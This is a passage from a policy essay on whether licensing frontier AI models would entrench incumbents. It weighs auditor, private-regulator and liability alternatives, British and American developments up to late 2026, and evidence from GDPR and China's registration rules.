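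One way round this is to regulate by the size of the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested rules that would apply once a developer's total annual spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. In the invented example, such a rule could cover the £1 billion developer and leave out the £20 million one, whatever their models could do. But any exemption that protects competition leaves some models unchecked, wherever the threshold is set, and a small company might build something dangerous cheaply. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* similarly criticised Altman's plan, arguing that licensing was especially inadequate if it covered only efforts above a certain scale.

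Hawley told Axios that he did not want "some hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with", because that would defeat the purpose. But the easier a licence is to get, the closer it comes to West's checkbox exercise. Blumenthal said there was a way to make sure smaller companies could comply, but did not say what it was. Mitchell suggested, more specifically, licensing individual developers who train commercial models above some threshold, rather than their employers. A firm would then pay for a licence for each such developer, so the cost would at least rise with size.

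The more general reply is that a rule can be right even if a company benefits from it. Critics sometimes explain safety regulation with the story of the bootlegger and the Baptist. Baptists campaigned for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers quietly welcomed it because it removed their legal competition. The R Street Institute cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists. But the Baptists could have been right about drinking even though bootleggers profited from the ban, and a licence that benefited OpenAI could also prevent a disaster. OpenAI's interest is a reason to look closely at who writes the tests and who is exempt.

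Ball also doubted that the leading AI companies were the only group to worry about. He argued that technology companies had rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation to protect themselves from competition. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might have more reason to influence a central AI regulator, since AI threatens their work. They might, for example, press for a rule that a licensed professional must check a chatbot's output, which would still be regulatory capture but would hurt OpenAI, among others.

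### Would the alternatives be any harder to capture?

Shortly after the hearing, an article in The Conversation argued that a new agency could come under the influence of the industry it regulated, and suggested licensing auditors instead of AI companies. Developers would then not need permission to build, which would remove the most obvious barrier to entry. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* likewise favoured outside audits under government oversight, because they would let officials verify companies' claims without a huge increase in staff. However, if developers choose and pay their own auditors, strict auditors may lose business to lenient ones. The Conversation article warned of "narrow audits that promote the appearance of compliance", so West's fear of box-ticking applies to audits too. The price of an audit would also burden small developers more than large ones.

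In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) proposed a way to make competition between private regulators useful, an idea they first published in 2019. Clark works at Anthropic, which would probably be subject to the scheme. A government would set the result it wanted, such as high confidence that a model could not help terrorists make biological weapons. It would then license several private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the target. Officials might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that was cheating.

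Hadfield and Clark admitted that private regulators could collude with their customers. As warnings, they cited credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight when they failed before the 2008 financial crisis, and the American aviation regulator, which had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. They also conceded that competition is hard to sustain where only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. This is a serious weakness at the frontier, because a regulator with three possible customers has a strong reason not to offend any of them and may well depend on those companies more than a public agency would.

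Gans preferred registration followed by liability for any harm a model actually caused. Dickinson would go further and rely mostly on the existing law of fraud, negligence and contract. This approach requires no permits, and a company cannot easily capture a succession of different judges and juries. But it can lobby the legislature for immunity, or use its money to outlast the people suing it. Liability may also burden open-weight developers. Ball argued that a court could nearly always find that the developer would have been safer keeping the model closed, so developers who published openly would in practice have to pay for harm however careful they had been. He added that only about half the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, and that lawyers tend to sue the company with the most money rather than the one most at fault.

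Ball's own scheme is voluntary. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one and audited every year. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To keep the private bodies independent, Ball suggested making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff from the industry. If a body neglected its work, the commission could close it, and all its clients would lose their protection. This is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

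A start-up could build a model under this system without asking anyone's permission. But if certification were expensive, OpenAI could have protection from lawsuits that its smaller competitors lacked, so a fixed cost could favour incumbents here too. The threat to close a certifier also becomes less believable as the certifier grows. If most of the leading developers had signed up with one lax certifier, closing it would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would be under great pressure to leave it open.

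## What events since 2023 show

By December 2026 neither Britain nor the United States had a licensing regime for AI models, so nobody can compare a licensed AI market with an unlicensed one. The available evidence is indirect and comes from what Labour did with Powell's idea, what the leading companies later asked for, how competition developed without licences, and what happened under similar rules elsewhere.

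### Labour's policy after Powell

The licence disappeared from Labour's public promises within five months. In November 2023 Peter Kyle promised that a Labour government would require firms to report before training models above a capability threshold, and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight, LBC reported. By February 2024 he was proposing a statutory code that would also require companies to share their test data with the government, according to Deniston and colleagues. Kyle's plan would have delayed a start-up much less than Powell's because it required reports rather than permission, but developers would still have had to judge a model's capabilities before training it.

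The same month, Chi Onwurah, Labour's shadow science minister, told an open-source software conference in London that Labour would impose binding rules on "a small group of companies" building the most powerful models. The Stack's *Labour will wrap regulation around big tech, slice red tape* reported that she also promised a regulatory innovation office to remove barriers that held back other firms. Onwurah compared the trust people need in technology to their trust in food and electrical products. Powell had cited medicines and nuclear power, which need official permission, but most food and electrical goods can be sold in Britain without prior approval of each product.

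Neither Kyle nor Onwurah seems to have explained why Labour dropped the licence. Limiting the rules to a few companies addresses the complaint that licences burden newcomers, but it would equally have suited a party that wanted to look friendly to business before an election. There is no sign that Powell has returned to the idea, though she has had plenty of opportunities. She lost the technology brief to Kyle in September 2023 and became Labour's deputy leader in October 2025.

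Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won that July, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Deniston and colleagues noted that the speech did not contain the AI bill the press had expected.

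No such bill had followed by the end of 2026. People mostly attributed the delay to concerns about growth. A member of the House of Lords said that Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law, since a developer who trains on unlicensed material usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than a prosecution. Narayan's point about infrastructure is stronger, because hardly anyone in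 Britain could build a frontier model, so a licence to do so would have had few applicants.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in the summer of 2026, has moved towards binding powers by another route. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose was to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and detailed rules and consultation would follow.

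Critics thought the amendment went much further. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The amendment would not create a licensing regime, because developers would not need permission to build or release a model. But it could reach well beyond the handful of companies in the manifesto. On Smith's reading, if an energy company used a model or built on an open-weight one, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Even a small developer with a small computing budget could then come under the rules because of who had chosen its model.

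Smith also cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith blamed regulatory friction, but Britain had no licence for models, so the figure can't measure how a licence would affect releases. It does suggest that some developers are willing to make British customers wait, which would weaken a British regulator's threat to refuse permission.

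Two parliamentary committees found that the gaps from 2023 were still there. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) dealt with discrimination and privacy, which are close to the harms Powell had named. It criticised the lack of a single body to co-ordinate AI regulation, and said large developers could pass liability to the businesses using their models, which were often less able to prevent harm. Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy. These included the absence of a legal right for officials to examine models, a duty to produce safety evidence before release, and a power to halt a model's deployment. A law that filled these three gaps would be close to a release licence, although the committee's five suggested approaches, including a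 statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, do not mention licences by name.

### Who advises the British government

Riedl and others warned in 2023 that regulators would depend on the companies for expertise. Britain has partly addressed this problem. Its AI Security Institute, which grew out of Sunak's taskforce, employs more than 100 technical specialists to test advanced models, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). He said the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks, but he also described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release.

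The institute therefore has its own experts but still depends on the companies' cooperation. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, pointed out that the institute cannot make a company take part, or stop one from releasing a model that tests show to be dangerous. He wanted a separate regulator with those powers. To address the objection that companies might then share less with the institute, he suggested strict limits on what it could pass to the regulator. His proposal is a practical answer to one danger of voluntary access, that testers may avoid displeasing the companies that grant it.

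On 30 November Burnham gave a committee of MPs four principles for AI: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and a focus on using AI for good. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript. Burnham said the principles had come partly from his conversations with "the leading players in the labs, including Anthropic", some of whom had said intervention was needed. This resembles the agenda-setting that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

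But Burnham also quoted a letter from the institute warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. When the government's own scientists and the companies both raise an alarm, it is difficult to tell whose influence mattered. A prime minister who never spoke to the companies would also be badly informed. Better evidence of capture would be a specific safeguard that the government dropped or weakened at a company's request, and the public record of these talks contains no example of this.

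Burnham said developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and keep them from bad ones. That remark could matter a great deal to open-weight developers, because they cannot control who uses a model once they have published it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a British AI bill. According to Barker's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026), he wants major safeguards ahead of the G20 summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. Until then, Britain is likely to rely mainly on voluntary cooperation for its most advanced models, plus whatever powers the cyber bill provides.

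### What the leading companies asked for later

Altman later stopped asking for a licence, which suggests that keeping competitors out was not his main reason for wanting one. In May 2025 he told the Senate that America needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". The hearing was about competition with China, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, noted that his testimony hardly touched on AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023. When the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be, Altman said it would be disastrous. He came close to rejecting his own earlier proposal, although Cruz's wording invited that answer.

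Altman's reversal counts against the theory that OpenAI saw licences as a lasting advantage, because its competitors were stronger in 2025 than they had been two years earlier. But Altman told Cruz that American AI was ahead of China's by "not a huge amount of time". A licence that delayed OpenAI while Chinese developers carried on would have protected it poorly, so self-interest could explain both positions. Senators' interests had also shifted, mostly from risk in 2023 to winning in 2025. The testimony shows that OpenAI's support for licensing was not firm, but not whether Altman meant what he said in 2023.

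Anthropic's lobbying is more informative because the company proposed specific legal text. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, model evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

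Licensing appeals to its supporters because it puts the burden of proof on developers. Under the draft, officials would instead have had to prove to a judge that a model was extremely dangerous, probably using evidence that the developer held. The draft also left out the revocable licences that Hadfield and Anthropic's own Clark had relied on to keep private regulators strict.

This bill is hard to call a barrier to new competitors, because a newcomer could have built and released a model without asking permission. It fits much better with West's worry that the leading companies would get rules light enough to carry on as before. There is a respectable reason to involve a court, though, because officials might otherwise block a model if they dislike its politics or its maker. The draft was also an attempt to influence Congress, not a law. The company agreed to change some of it after it leaked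 and people criticised it, which is roughly how the public would hope to find out about such an attempt.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would take nearly the opposite approach and require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. It is the closest American proposal to the release licence that Anderljung and colleagues described. It was one of three major proposals for regulating frontier AI in Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The companies' response to Schiff's bill will test Paul Barrett's prediction that they would find fault with every specific proposal.

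### Competition without a licence

The most capable models come from a small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, even though no Western government has required a licence to build them. Britain has no developer of its own at that level. Something other than licensing must explain this concentration, most likely the cost of computing power, as Greg Clark had warned in 2023. This weakens any suggestion that avoiding licences keeps the market open, but it doesn't answer Gans's argument that a licence would add a further restriction.

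Open-weight developers have done better than computing costs alone would predict. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind. Open-weight developers still compete with Google, though they are not "lapping" it as Luke Sernau's leaked memo had claimed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expected the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption.

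A short lag between closed and open-weight models makes a capability threshold matter much more to open-weight developers than it seemed to in 2023. According to Ritchie, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities in 2026. If a regulator had set its threshold at that level of hacking ability, only one or two closed models might have crossed it at first. With a lag of a few months, open-weight developers would probably have reached it within a year. If the licence then required them to monitor users or recall models, they would have had to stop publishing the weights of their best ones.

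American and British open-weight developers would suffer most from such a rule, because Chinese developers could keep publishing models abroad and people could keep downloading them. The leading closed developers would lose some competitors, and the public would gain less safety than the rule was meant to provide. This is a stronger argument against a national licence than most that critics made in 2023. It is weaker against an international agreement that included China, and it leaves the original problem unsolved, since a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities is dangerous whoever publishes it.

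The events around Mythos also show that powerful models can have gatekeepers without a licensing law. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, chose which organisations could use it early to strengthen their defences. Ritchie objected that the company made this decision in discussion with businesses such as Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, while the British government had no formal say. He also pointed out that the US government later blocked non-Americans from using a related Anthropic model, Fable, after its release.

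The restriction on Mythos may well have been wise. But a company that was free to choose its customers could give some businesses a head start over their rivals, and those left out had nobody to appeal to. A public licensing body could at least publish its criteria and answer to Parliament. People who worry about licences concentrating power should compare them with this arrangement as well as with an open market.

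### Data protection law and China's registration system

The best measurements of how a demanding rule affects competition come from privacy regulation, not AI. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts how organisations use personal data, came into force in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. For more than 27,000 of the most popular websites, they recorded which suppliers each site used before and after enforcement began.

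One week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep big suppliers than small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Most of the increase in concentration came from suppliers that handle personal data, and from Google and Facebook gaining share.

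This supports the critics of licensing on one point. A rule that applies to everybody can help the largest companies even if they did not write it. However, the number of suppliers and the level of concentration across the whole market had returned to roughly their earlier levels by the end of 2018. The change did last in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

The comparison with AI is loose. Data protection law did not require suppliers to get a permit. It affected them mainly through their customers, who seem to have dropped the suppliers they thought risky or could do without. Licensing would apply directly to developers and completely exclude any that were refused, so the effect could be larger and last longer. But the data protection rules covered companies of every size, while most proposals for AI licences would exempt small developers. The study gives good reason to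 expect incumbents to benefit somewhat from a broad rule like the one Powell's words could have described, but it can't show how much they would gain from a narrow one.

China's rules are closer in subject to Powell's proposal. Since August 2023 a company offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024. Officials can examine a service and keep it off the market, so the system is stricter than ordinary registration and resembles a licence to release. But it does not cover research and development that stays out of public use, so a company does not need permission to train a model. The rules also differ in purpose, because they are partly meant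 to enforce political censorship.

Hundreds of registrations suggest that official checks before launch need not limit a market to four or five companies. The total does not show how many developers gave up, how long the others waited, or whether large companies got through faster. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became one of the world's leading open-weight developers while these rules were in force, but it was backed by a successful hedge fund, which would have made compliance much easier to afford than it is for most start-ups.
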